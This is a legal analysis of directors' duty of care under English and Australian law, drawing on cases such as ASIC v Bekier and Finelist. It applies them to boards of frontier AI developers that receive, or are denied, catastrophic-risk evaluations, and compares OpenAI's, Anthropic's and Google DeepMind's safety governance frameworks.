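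North met the chief executive and the finance director for 30 to 40 minutes and then let the matter drop. He did not speak to the managers who had made the allegations, tell the other non-executives or go to the auditors, and he never had the board discuss the allegations without the accused in the room. Reeve soon lost his job. The judge accepted that North did not know about the kiting, but found that he had failed at a moment that called for "decisive, courageous and independent action".

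Christopher Swan, the chief executive, had signed cheques for £1 million and £4 million from one group company to another, and two more for the same amounts going back. The judge accepted that Swan, too, did not know what was going on, but held that such cheques "called out for comment and enquiry" and barred him from being a director for four years.

The judge took a different view of a circular to shareholders that overstated the company's cash by about £8 million. CMS reports that the figure had jumped from £2.363 million to £10.363 million in a late draft. The judge thought Swan could leave such figures to the finance director and the advisers, who gave him a reasonable explanation for the change. Someone could fairly argue that a cash balance that more than quadruples between drafts also calls for inquiry. It seems to have helped Swan that specialists had prepared the figure and explained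 the change, whereas nobody had explained why he was sending £5 million to a sister company and getting it straight back.

Equitable Life v Bowley concerned reliance on outside experts. The insurer had sold pensions with a guaranteed rate of payment, and when the guarantee became expensive, it cut the bonuses of customers who used it. The House of Lords held in 2000 that this was not allowed, which cost Equitable about £1.5 billion. Equitable then sued nine former non-executives for not taking legal advice sooner. They replied that the company's actuaries had reassured them. They also said they could not have been expected to pick out the details of the bonus policy from one paragraph in the long, complicated papers for a 1996 meeting, which some of them were not routinely expected to attend.

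In 2003 Langley J refused to throw the claim out. He did not think City Equitable represented modern law if it meant that directors could place "unquestioning reliance" on other people to do their jobs. He thought it arguable that a company could look to its non-executives for "independence of judgment", and that directors who missed a meeting had to find out what had happened there. Mondaq's *UK Decision Puts Life Company Non Executive Directors On Notice* (2003) reports that a note between directors had discussed a way of making the change that would draw "less attention", a concern the formal papers did not mention.

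In Equitable Life v Bowley, Langley J decided only that the claim against the non-executives deserved a trial, and said he did not mean that it was right "or even probably right". Equitable dropped the claim in 2005, so no court decided whether one paragraph in a thick bundle of papers was enough to put those directors at fault. Lawyers still often cite the case as if the non-executives had lost.

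### Four kinds of ignorance

A director may not know about a risk because the board has no system for reporting it, because nobody reads what the system produces, because the director ignored a red flag, or because somebody used deception to defeat a system that otherwise worked. The strength of the case for breach depends heavily on the reason.

Where no reporting system exists, the case against a director is strong if a competent director would have seen that the company needed one. Directors cannot supervise delegated work that they never hear about. At the extreme, in Lexi Holdings v Luqman, a judge held that two directors had breached their duties by "total inactivity". Brumder v Motornet (2013) involved a more ordinary lapse. Peter Brumder was the only director and shareholder of a garage business. A hydraulic ramp severed his finger, and he sued the company for failing to maintain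 the ramp. He lost because he should have seen to the maintenance himself. Ashtons Legal's *When blaming yourself just won't wash* explains that the court held he should have been aware of his health and safety duties and had breached his duty as a director by neglecting them.

The accident alone did not put Brumder in breach. The company had an absolute duty to maintain the ramp, but he owed only reasonable care, as the judges noted in *Brumder v Motornet Service and Repairs Ltd and Another*. A claimant against a large board would have to show that a reasonable board would have wanted reports on the risk in question. That is easy for machinery in a garage. It would be much harder for a danger that nobody in the industry had yet thought of. (Delaware courts also ask, under the Caremark decision, whether a board had a reporting system, but they require proof of bad faith.)

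The case against directors who don't read their reports is also strong, and usually easier to prove, because the company's records show what they received. XE Solutions, a company set up to sell water-purification products, took part in a VAT fraud in 2012 through 28 transactions. Its non-executive chair had thirty years of management experience and understood his role as helping with investors. He signed accounts that covered 27 of the transactions, but learned of them only when he met the tax authority, HMRC, in 2013.

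The accounts also showed a sudden leap in turnover. The chair accepted an explanation that it came from product trials, although, as the judge pointed out, trials cost money rather than bring it in. He knew that his fellow directors had criminal records but had checked only enough to "rule out something really grotesque", according to Mishcon de Reya's *The Court disqualifies experienced non-executive director* (2022). The judge disqualified him for four years. Leaving operations to the others may have been a reasonable decision, as the solicitors Machins note, but failing to investigate the turnover was not. Another law firm, FSP, cites the case as an example of the subjective limb raising the standard for an experienced director.

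The case against a director is weaker when the important fact is hard to find. The XE figures were in accounts that the chair had signed. The Equitable directors had a better excuse than that chair. A director who missed one line on page 140 of a system card would have an even better excuse, unless the line fell within that director's own expertise.

The case against a director is usually strongest when the director ignored a red flag, because the court only has to decide what a reasonable director would have done next, not how curious that director would have been. North had heard the allegations, and the Barings managers had seen the requests for money. BCR Publishing's *High Court finds Deloitte & Touche negligent in its audit of Barings* reports that the judge in a later lawsuit against the bank's auditors found that Barings had kept funding Leeson "without any serious attempt" to find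 out why he needed the money. A strong case does not guarantee a heavy penalty, and the Finelist judge put both North and Swan in the lowest category of seriousness.

The case against directors is weakest when they had a sensible system and somebody got around it by deception. Dabhia's barrister quoted a passage from *Palmer's Company Law*, a standard textbook, about a rogue whom everyone reasonably trusts and whose frauds fool even the auditors. According to the passage, it is then "virtually impossible" to show that the uninvolved directors caused the loss.

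The British government tried to go further after the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018. The Insolvency Service, the agency that brings disqualification cases, sought to ban five former non-executives. According to Erskine Chambers, the government argued that they should "bear responsibility" for the executives' alleged misconduct over the accounts, and that they "ought to have known" that certain steps were inappropriate. It dropped the case on 13 October 2023, three days before the trial was due. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Carillion NED test case proceedings dropped* (2023) called this a relief for non-executives who feared "unrealistic standards". The firm had acted for the directors, and the court never ruled on the government's arguments. If the government had won on its first argument, non-executives might have had to answer for false accounts however many questions they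 had asked.

Mr Peterson's deception did not excuse Dabhia or Mrs Peterson, even though he had apparently satisfied the auditors, because one good question would have exposed it. Both said he would have talked them round if they had asked questions. The judges wanted to know what explanation he could have given that would have satisfied a reasonable director, and neither had offered one. When outside accountants came in, one of them stopped the trading as soon as he learned who was on the other side of the swaps.

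Directors' ignorance of a withheld evaluation could be of any of these kinds. They may never have arranged to receive test results, or the result may have been in an annex that nobody opened. They may have heard that the head of testing had resigned in protest and not asked why. Or they may have asked for every result and received a set that looked complete but had one missing. The harm to the public could be the same in each case, but the directors in the last example would probably not have breached their duty.

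### Whether the law rewards directors for not asking

Critics of standards that depend on knowledge argue that they give directors a reason to stay ignorant. The English cases offer some support for this, and a cynical non-executive might conclude from them that it is better not to be approached by whistle-blowers. The three XE directors who knew about the fraud were banned for between 11 and 14 years, while the chair, who did not know, was banned for four. At Finelist, the government brought proceedings against four directors. North, the only non-executive among the four, had heard the allegations, and the government did not bring proceedings against the colleagues he never told.

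Some of this difference is fair, because joining in a fraud is worse than missing one. Section 174 is also much less open to the criticism than a standard based purely on knowledge, because a court asks what a diligent director would have done. A director who avoids learning about the business breaks the first Barings proposition before any red flag appears. Dabhia is the best example. He avoided finding out who was on the other side of the swaps, and that made him liable.

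Ignorance still protects directors on matters that a reasonable director would not ask about. Suppose that most non-executives at AI developers would be satisfied with a summary of the weapons tests. One director asks for the raw results anyway, sees something alarming, and votes for release without saying anything. She is clearly in breach. Another director who read only the summary and voted the same way has probably done nothing wrong, so her extra diligence has exposed her to a claim that he does not face.

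She is in trouble for staying silent after she learned of the danger, and she could have protected herself by speaking up. But speaking up may delay a product that the company has spent billions on, and she may lose her seat. A director who expects these consequences can avoid them by not asking for the raw results, and she will not breach her duty as long as other reasonable directors would not have asked either. This gap in the law is wider in a young industry, where each board that asks little makes it safer for the others to do the same.

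Adding the words "ought to know or ascertain" to section 174 would close only part of the gap. It would increase a director's exposure to liability for failing to ask a reasonable question, because a court could treat the director as having known the answer. It would not cover questions that a reasonable director would not ask, because constructive knowledge is also limited to what a reasonable person would have found out.

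Holding directors liable whatever they knew, as the first argument in the Carillion case came close to doing, would remove any reward for ignorance. Directors would want to learn everything, because only preventing the harm would protect them. But they would also be liable for harm that no question could have prevented, such as harm concealed by an executive's skilful lie. The worry that liability drives good people away, which the evidence from the 1990s hardly supported, would then be much more serious.

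Another limit of the duty to inquire is that it binds the director who asks, and an executive who prefers not to answer may still leave things out. In ASIC v Bekier, about the casino operator Star Entertainment, the Australian regulator sued executives as well as non-executives. A direct question makes omissions harder. An executive who leaves a test out of the board papers can later say it seemed preliminary, but if a director has asked in a minuted meeting whether any test of the model gave a worrying result, the executive has to disclose the result or lie to the board.

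## When executives keep information from the board

The executive in the opening example, who leaves a worrying test out of the board papers, closely resembles some executives at Star Entertainment, a listed Australian company that ran casinos in Sydney and Queensland. They had strong signs that criminals might be using the Sydney casino to launder money, and they passed little of this on to the board. In December 2022 the companies regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sued eleven directors and officers. Two executives settled. On 5 March 2026 Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court held in ASIC v Bekier that the chief executive and the chief legal and risk officer had broken their duty of care, and that the seven non-executive directors had not.

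### The Australian duty

Section 180(1) of Australia's Corporations Act 2001 requires "the degree of care and diligence that a reasonable person would exercise" if they held the same office and had the same responsibilities as the defendant, in a company in the same circumstances. The judgment's catchwords, reproduced in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)*, follow this wording closely.

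Section 174 binds only directors, while Australia's section 180 also binds other officers, such as a company secretary. Star's chief legal and risk officer had no seat on the board, so her English equivalent would owe no duty under section 174. The Australian section also refers to the responsibilities a person holds, while section 174 refers to the functions a director carries out. Under the Australian wording, the safety chair who never called a meeting could not rely on her inaction, because she held the responsibility whether or not she did the work.

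Unlike section 174, section 180 does not mention skill and has no separate subjective limb, but in practice the difference is small. According to Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board*, Justice Lee held that the duty varies with an officer's skills and training, and that Star's most senior lawyer should have recognised that colleagues might be relying on her to warn them of legal risks. An English judge would expect the same of a lawyer on a board.

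### What the executives knew and what the board read

Junket operators bring wealthy gamblers to a casino, often on credit, and share in the proceeds. Star's largest junket operator was Suncity, run by a Mr Chau. Star's turnover from Suncity rose from about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). Suncity had its own gaming room in the Sydney casino, Salon 95.

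Star's chief executive, Matthias Bekier, learned from an email in May 2018 that people in Salon 95 were exchanging cash for chips and arriving with large amounts of cash. The email later reached Paula Martin, then general counsel and company secretary. That same month, the accountants KPMG reported that Star's money-laundering risk was high and that the company had no documented way of assessing the risk from junkets. Star did not ask where junket operators got their money. Bekier had the full report by 10 July.

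According to HSF Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026), the non-executives received a summary of KPMG's work that left out these deficiencies, along with an assurance that management had agreed an action for each recommendation. For the board meeting of 26 July 2018, their only written information about Suncity and Salon 95 was a reference in the chief executive's May report.

In June 2019, Martin received a report from the Hong Kong Jockey Club stating that Suncity "clearly involves a number of criminal enterprises". She did not pass it to the board. That summer, newspapers alleged that organised crime groups were operating at the casinos of Star's rival Crown, and named Suncity. When Star's board asked for information, a member of Martin's team drafted a paper that mentioned Suncity and Mr Chau, but Martin removed those passages.

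A separate deception involved Star's bank, National Australia Bank. The Chinese card network China UnionPay banned the use of its cards to withdraw money for gambling, but Star's customers obtained more than A$900 million with the cards at the bank's machines between 2013 and 2019. When the bank asked what the money was for, Star replied by describing hotels, restaurants and entertainment. Martin reviewed and approved the reply of 7 November 2019, knowing it was false.

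### Why the two executives were liable

Justice Lee worked out what a reasonable person in each job, knowing what that executive knew, would have told the board, and by when. Bekier knew the risks were higher than the board papers suggested, so he should have seen that the papers were missing something important. By the July 2018 meeting he should have told the other directors what was in the email about Salon 95. By 16 August he should have made inquiries about Mr Chau and another junket operator, Mr Qin, reported back, and recommended suspending business with both until the board was satisfied. The judge found similar failures in 2019, and another in March 2020, when Bekier read a letter from the bank containing a statement he knew to be false and did not ask to see the rest of the correspondence.

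Bekier relied on Australia's statutory business judgment rule, which stops courts from second-guessing informed, good-faith decisions. The defence failed because he had made no decision about Suncity to protect. Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* explains that, on his own evidence, he had never considered the matter. The defence could fail in the same way for an AI executive who never considers whether to send a test result to the board. An executive who weighs the result, records why it looks unreliable and decides to hold it back for a week has at least exercised judgment.

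Hanrahan (2026), in *ASIC and The Star*, counts four successful allegations out of seven against Bekier. Bekier had not broken his duty by approving more credit for the junkets, or in how he managed the relationship with Mr Qin.

Martin argued that she reported to the chief executive, and that telling the board was his job. The judge disagreed, because her duty was to the company and she had a direct line to its chairman. It did not help her that Bekier already knew much of the same information. She also argued that the board's request for a paper on the Crown allegations set the limits of what she had to report. The judge thought this unsustainable, because if she knew of a foreseeable risk and that nobody had raised it with the board, she had to speak up whether or not anyone had asked.

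That duty had limits too. ASIC argued that Martin should have stopped the dealings with Suncity, or at least recommended that the board stop them. Justice Lee held that she had no authority to end them and no general duty to recommend it. By analogy, the head of testing at an AI developer would not have to argue against releasing a model, but would have to make sure that the people deciding had the test results. That is much easier to demand of someone whose salary depends on the company.

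On 17 June 2026, the Federal Court of Australia ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. It ordered Martin to pay A$400,000 and banned her for seven years, a ban she did not oppose. ASIC had asked for A$1.3 million and eight years for Bekier, and A$1.1 million and seven years for Martin. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (2026), Justice Lee wrote that he would have imposed larger fines if ASIC had not already agreed lenient terms with the two executives who settled. The former chief casino officer, who admitted failing to tell the board what he knew about Salon 95, had paid A$180,000 and accepted an 18-month ban. The former finance chief had paid A$60,000 and accepted a nine-month ban for his part in the email to the bank.

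Bekier and Martin both appealed on 14 July 2026, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026), so the findings against them could still change. ASIC chose not to appeal the dismissal of its case against the non-executives.

### Why the non-executives were cleared

ASIC's case against the non-executives centred on two written resolutions, in November 2017 and February 2018, that raised the credit limits of Mr Qin and Mr Chau. ASIC argued that a reasonable director who received such a request would have asked for fresh information on the operator's background. The answer would have contained troubling material, and the director would then have questioned whether Star should deal with the operator at all. ASIC said the non-executives breached their duty because they did none of this.

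Justice Lee held, in a passage that Ashurst quotes, that what the directors would have been told "cannot logically inform" whether a reasonable director would have asked. It is circular to use the troubling answer as evidence that the question was necessary. The reason for asking has to come from what the director already knew or ought to have known.

So he looked at what the non-executives knew when they approved the credit. Both operators were long-standing customers. An independent report commissioned by the casino regulator had found in December 2016 that Star had adequate systems for handling the money-laundering risks of junkets, and the government's financial-crime agency had completed a favourable review in 2017. The request before the directors concerned creditworthiness. A reasonable non-executive would have assumed that managers were still checking the operators' backgrounds and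 would raise any serious problem. Nothing in this gave the directors a reason to ask, so the first step failed, and the later steps depended on it.

The judge also refused to let ASIC build one hypothetical on another. Under ASIC's approach, a director could breach section 180 by failing to act on facts that the director did not know and that ASIC had not alleged the director knew. The judge regarded this as an impermissible extension of the section. Ignorance is still not an automatic defence in Australia. As in England, a director who ignores a warning can be in breach for failing to ask questions, but the regulator has to prove that failure separately.

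Hindsight bias is a related problem, but it is harder to avoid than circularity, which a careful lawyer can keep out of an argument. It affects the person judging, who knows the outcome and finds it hard to forget. By the time of the trial, a public inquiry had examined Star's failings in detail, and a credit approval for Suncity looked like an obvious moment to stop and think. Justice Lee, who quoted Kierkegaard's remark that life "can only be understood backwards", found that parts of ASIC's case may have suffered from this bias. In his view, some of the allegations overstated the threat to the casino licences at the time, and others assumed that a reasonable director would have acted more drastically than he thought reasonable.

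ASIC also had to argue both that the executives had kept vital information from the board and that the board should have noticed the danger from the information it had. Both can be true, because executives may hide the worst facts and still reveal enough to worry an attentive reader. But any evidence that the executives hid the problem well made it harder to blame the non-executives for missing it. Corrs' *Governance accountability after ASIC v Bekier & Ors* concludes that ASIC could not show that the non-executives had enough notice of the underlying risks.

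The non-executives won partly because of how both sides ran the case. The non-executives chose not to give evidence, so ASIC had to rely on minutes and board papers to prove what they knew, and the judge considered only the allegations ASIC had actually made. He was not impressed by the board, writing that the minutes gave no picture of directors "actively pressing management with difficult questions". The one notable exception he found was a Mr Sheppard, who had pressed for details of the credit evaluation. At the penalty stage, the judge warned against reading the dismissal of the claims against the non-executives as an endorsement of how the board had worked.

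Justice Lee was also unsympathetic to complaints about paperwork. Star's December 2017 board pack was 235 pages long. An appendix contained a database report that the Chinese authorities had reportedly detained Mr Qin in 2012 over alleged money laundering, which the main paper did not mention. The non-executives argued that they could not reasonably be expected to read such packs in full. Justice Lee replied that directors are responsible for controlling the volume and timing of what they receive. A director may use an AI system to help with the reading, preferably under a policy the board has adopted, but must also read the papers personally. This is relevant to directors of AI developers, who are probably more tempted than most to have a model condense a 200-page system card.

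### Applying the reasoning to a withheld evaluation

In the earlier example, a developer's staff found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose the board normally receives a summary of the weapons tests before each release. This time the summary covers the usual tests and looks complete, but an executive has left out one worrying result from an extra experiment. The directors ask sensible questions and receive confident answers. After the attack, a claimant argues that they should have asked for the experiment's results.

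The claim against the directors fails on Justice Lee's reasoning. Only the experiment's result suggests that anyone should have asked about it, and the directors did not know the result. They can point to a run of proper summaries, as Star's directors could point to two favourable reviews. The executive is in a similar position to Bekier or Martin.

Now suppose that the developer's safety framework requires a weapons evaluation before every release, with the results going to the board. The papers for this release contain no results, and the directors approve it anyway. The claimant no longer needs to mention what the test found. The directors knew that a release was coming, that the framework required a report and that they had not received one. A reasonable director would have asked for it even if the result was certain to be reassuring, just as a director asks for the annual accounts without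 suspecting fraud.

The missing report also removes much of the tension that damaged ASIC's case. An executive who leaves a result out of an otherwise complete summary may deceive the board, and the better the deception, the stronger the directors' defence. But an executive who sends nothing when a report is due cannot hide its absence, so the claimant can blame the executive for not sending it and the directors for not noticing, without either claim weakening the other. Star's credit resolutions were different, because the judge did not think they called for fresh background checks.

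A claimant might also argue that a bad result was likely enough to justify asking, whatever the schedule. This is a fair argument, and Justice Lee's reasoning allows it, but the claimant must show that the question was necessary from facts known beforehand, not from the actual answer. If the previous model fell just short of a weapons threshold and the new one is much stronger, a director who knows both facts has a reason to ask about the new model's tests before any result exists. The claimant has to prove those facts from papers the director received before the vote, and a judge must still avoid hindsight when deciding how alarming they looked.

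Researchers run many informal experiments outside regular reporting, and a board that demanded all the results would be overwhelmed by the kind of pack Justice Lee complained about. But if the reporting rule covers only scheduled evaluations, an executive can keep a frightening result from the board by calling the experiment preliminary. Requiring executives to report any result above a set level to the board, whatever the status of the test, would make that harder and leave an executive who broke the rule with little excuse.

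An English judge could consider the reasoning in ASIC v Bekier but would not have to follow it. Its point about circularity is one of logic and should hold in England too, but its approach to reliance may not. Mallesons reads the judgment as requiring directors to inquire only once they see a red flag, whereas in Weavering the English judge held Mrs Peterson liable although her barrister insisted that she had seen none. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since Justice Lee also required directors to put themselves in a position to monitor management. Delaware's Supreme Court took a similar view of basic reporting in Marchand v Barnhill, where the board of an ice-cream maker had no regular way of hearing about food safety.

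### An English executive's duty to tell the board

If an executive who is also a director withheld a result from the board, an English claimant could sue on several grounds. The simplest is section 174. A chief executive's functions include telling the board what it needs to know, and a reasonably diligent chief executive who had read a result like the one in the example would pass it on. If a head of safety who is not a director withheld the result, the company would have to rely mainly on the employment contract.

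The duty of loyalty can also require disclosure. In Item Software v Fassihi (2004), a software distributor was renegotiating its contract with an important supplier. Its sales and marketing director, Mr Fassihi, secretly offered to take over the contract through his own company, while encouraging his employer to press the supplier for better terms. The talks failed and the distributor lost the contract. The Court of Appeal held that he should have told the company what he was doing. Lady Justice Arden based this on the duty to act in good faith in the company's interests, not on a separate duty to confess. She reasoned that this duty will sometimes require a director to disclose his own misconduct, because no loyal director could think the company was better off not knowing.

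That duty, now in section 172, depends largely on what the director honestly believes. Fassihi was competing with his own employer, so he was clearly not acting in good faith. It is much harder to accuse an AI executive of disloyalty for omitting a result they honestly think is unreliable. The better claim is under section 174, where the test is whether a competent executive would have made that judgement and kept it from the board.

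The hardest case is the executive who thinks the result is sound but hides it, and sincerely believes that the company will do better if the release goes ahead. Saxon Woods v Costa raised a similar problem. A shareholders' agreement required a company and its investors to work towards a sale by the end of 2019. The chairman, Mr Costa, thought that waiting would bring a better price, so he worked to delay the sale and hid this from the other directors. The trial judge accepted that he believed he was acting in the company's interests, and found no breach of section 172. In 2025 the Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a director who deceives the board is not acting in good faith, even if he believes the outcome will be good.

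The UK Supreme Court ruled on the case in 2026, and the reach of section 172 now depends on its judgment. The judgment matters less to the AI executive's position than it might seem, because section 174 contains no exception for good intentions. A sincere belief that the directors would make a mistake if they saw the evidence is a poor reason for a careful executive to withhold it, since the board appointed the executive and is entitled to decide for itself.

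The Carillion executives fared much worse than the non-executives, whose disqualification case the government dropped. In 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates listed companies' announcements, decided to fine the former chief executive, Richard Howson, and two former finance directors, Richard Adam and Zafar Khan. It found that all three knew the construction business was deteriorating but failed to make the board and its audit committee aware of the risks, while the company published misleadingly positive statements. They challenged the fines but later withdrew, and the FCA imposed reduced fines in January 2026. The three also accepted disqualifications in 2023 of between eight and twelve and a half years.

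In both Carillion and Star, though by different legal routes, executives who knew of the problems were fined and disqualified from running companies, while the non-executives they had not told were not penalised. In Carillion, however, the FCA was enforcing rules on what listed companies tell investors, and most of those rules would not apply to an AI developer with no listed shares. A director who withheld a safety test at such a company might therefore breach their duty without the FCA having a case to bring.

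### Grenfell Tower and the board that managed it

Financial reporting has an advantage over safety reporting because accounts are due every year and someone outside the company checks them. The fire at Grenfell Tower in west London, which killed 72 people in June 2017, shows what can happen when the information concerns safety. The Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation, a company whose board included residents, managed the tower for the local council. It was responsible for assessing fire risks in the buildings it ran and dealing with the findings.

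The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, published in September 2024, criticised Robert Black, chief executive of the tenant management organisation that managed the tower, for a persistent reluctance to tell its board and the council's scrutiny committees about matters affecting fire safety, including concerns raised by the London Fire Brigade. The Inquiry treated this as one of many failures, most of them by other bodies, including the companies that made and sold the combustible cladding. It had no power to decide whether anyone was legally liable, so its findings are not rulings on section 174.

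The directors needed to see the fire brigade's letters to ask why the organisation was receiving them, how much repair work was overdue and who was checking that it got done. Park J's intelligent layman would ask those questions. A board of residents and council nominees could not have known from such letters that the cladding was dangerous, so a better-informed board would not necessarily have prevented the fire.

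The tenants' board could have made fire safety a fixed item at every meeting, with the brigade's correspondence attached, so that directors would have asked why if there was none. A frontier developer's board can do the same with the company's evaluations. If outside testers can also write to the directors as well as to the executives, one honest person in either group is enough for a result to reach the board.

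## When catastrophic-risk evaluations become the board's business

A standing agenda item helps directors notice when a safety report is missing. But directors are at fault for not having such an item only if reviewing evaluations is part of their job. Under the objective limb of section 174, courts judge directors by the functions they carry out for the company, and no UK statute lists reviewing AI evaluations among them. A claimant would have to establish that function from the company's own documents, the laws and guidance that apply to it, or the practice of comparable boards.

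A company's documents are the easiest place to find out whether catastrophic-risk evaluations are the board's responsibility. If a board sets up a committee to oversee model safety, its members take on that work, and a court can ask what a reasonable member of such a committee would have done. Delaware law governs the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic, but both companies have published more than most about what their boards are supposed to see, and a court applying a standard like section 174 would start with those documents.

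### What developers promise their boards

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and can demand reports, and the board can reverse it. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee has authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

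The committee therefore has strong powers, but it is less clear what it receives without asking. Reports on a model's abilities and safeguards go to the Safety Advisory Group. The committee may call for them, but the framework sets no deadline for passing them on.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It requires staff to present important changes to the framework itself to the SSC. Its section on safety incidents covers notifying internal teams and outside authorities, but not directors.

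The same document makes the board of an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for overseeing "systemic risk" for EU purposes. This matters because section 228 of Ireland's Companies Act 2014 sets a two-part duty of care very like section 174's. It compares the director with somebody "in the same position", which is close to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's earlier wording. Other people, mostly in California, build and test the models, and the Irish directors may have little say over them. But the directors could hardly argue that overseeing the risk was somebody else's job when OpenAI has published a document assigning it to them.

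Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives the board more reports but fewer decisions. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a report's risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. After they approve a report, they must promptly send it, with their decision and the internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects directors.

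The directors therefore find out after the executives have decided, and on a timetable separate from releases. They could still intervene, because Delaware law puts a company's business under its board's direction, but the policy does not require a release to wait for them.

The one exception is that the board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report when a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that other developers' models create anyway. Involving the board makes sense here because a company relies on that argument only when it thinks the overall danger is high. But the executives who write the report are also best placed to judge how large a role the argument played, so in a borderline case they could decide whether the directors get a vote. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research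 institute GovAI of the first version of the policy with this rule, describes the trigger more broadly, as a decision "partly based" on marginal risk.

Under the policy, the board also receives quarterly updates on staff reports that the company may have broken its own rules, whether or not the reports proved correct. If a report is correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly. At least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer.

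Google DeepMind has published the least about its board, although it is the developer with an English company at its centre. The second version of its framework named three internal councils that might review a model. The third, from September 2025, refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Neither a director of DeepMind Technologies Limited nor a claimant could tell from that phrase whether it means the company's board.

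### How one study scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve developers' published frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. It gives each framework a percentage score on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a developer identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, and supports every score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

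The gap between the typical developer's commitments and the best existing ones was widest in governance. The median score was 20%, but a company that copied the best provision on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted methods that already exist, since banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. On risk analysis, the best provisions together reached only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

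OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90% on board oversight, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. OpenAI earned its score for its Safety and Security Committee's powers to demand information and its board's power to reverse decisions. Anthropic lost marks because its board had no committee dedicated to risk.

These scores are a poor guide to directors' exposure to liability under a duty of care. The researchers asked whether a board had a body with authority, which is a sensible question about institutional design, but a court considering a withheld evaluation would also ask whether a report was due. Anthropic's executives had to send reports to the board, so a director could notice if one was missing. OpenAI's committee could request anything, but if it requested nothing, its papers would show no gap. A claimant might well find it easier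 to prove a breach at the company that scored 25%.

All twelve developers scored zero on another criterion, a commitment to let outside testers write their reports without interference. Without that commitment, a board that relies on outside testing to check its executives may be reading a report those executives have edited. Anthropic, for example, could amend the METR summary before METR approved it.

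Stelling and colleagues set out the study's limits. They scored what companies wrote down, so a developer with a diligent board but a vague document would score badly. Scoring also involved judgment, and the criteria give more weight to whether a commitment exists than to its quality.

Both leading companies have since changed their arrangements. The study's scores for Anthropic reflect its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That version also required executives to share a deployment decision, and the evidence behind it, before going ahead. The current version has them share Risk Reports after approval, on a separate timetable. Since April 2026, the Trust has also gained the right to receive regular briefings, request an outside review of a Risk Report, and approve the choice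 of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). But trustees are not directors, so strengthening the Trust does little to define what the directors must do.

OpenAI's framework, which shared the top score for board oversight, has fallen out of date. The company had not revised it since April 2025, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's charitable commitments, even though a restructuring that October moved the SSC to the board of the non-profit that controls the business. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

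The restructuring also changed who has to review safety. The SSC is a committee of the non-profit's board, and the operating company's directors could argue that safety reviews are the committee's job. But in September 2026 every director of the non-profit except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the operating company's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, who works on evaluating frontier models for the US government, to its board and to the committee. He will attend the operating company's board only as a non-voting observer. Few directors would be held to a higher standard under a subjective limb like the one in section 174, which takes account of a director's own knowledge, skill and experience.

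### What the law requires of boards

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has the clearest official text on the subject. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for developers to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

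Under Commitment 8 of that chapter, signatories define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. They can satisfy the commitment by giving oversight to a committee of the board in its supervisory role, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Operational managers are responsible for individual risks, a senior executive who does not run the core business supports and monitors those managers, and someone such as the head of internal audit gives the overseers assurance that the system works. The people responsible must have enough money, staff and information to do the work.

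This gives a claimant a good answer to a director who says nobody told them safety was part of the role. But the code lets a company assign oversight to a body other than the board, so it does not require every director to review evaluations. Google could comply without assigning any oversight to the directors of its English company.

California takes a different approach in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which came into force in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the company faces penalties if it does not. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and what internal governance ensures that staff carry out the process, but the Act lets the company decide what part the board plays.

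SB 53 is more specific about complaints. A large developer must run an anonymous channel for staff who work on the most serious safety risks and who believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that it has broken the Act. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

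This rule would do a lot to prevent the situation at Finelist, where one non-executive heard the allegations and his colleagues did not. Every director would receive the same warning and have to decide what to do about it. The rule would also weaken the incentive to stay ignorant, because directors could not avoid a warning that the law requires the company to give them.

The rule would not catch every withheld evaluation. The tester in the opening example would have to think the omission serious enough to report, and a tester who agreed that the result was preliminary would say nothing. Directors might also not see a report for nearly three months, and a developer may release several models in that time. Directors who wanted to rely on the rule would be wise to ask to see urgent reports immediately.

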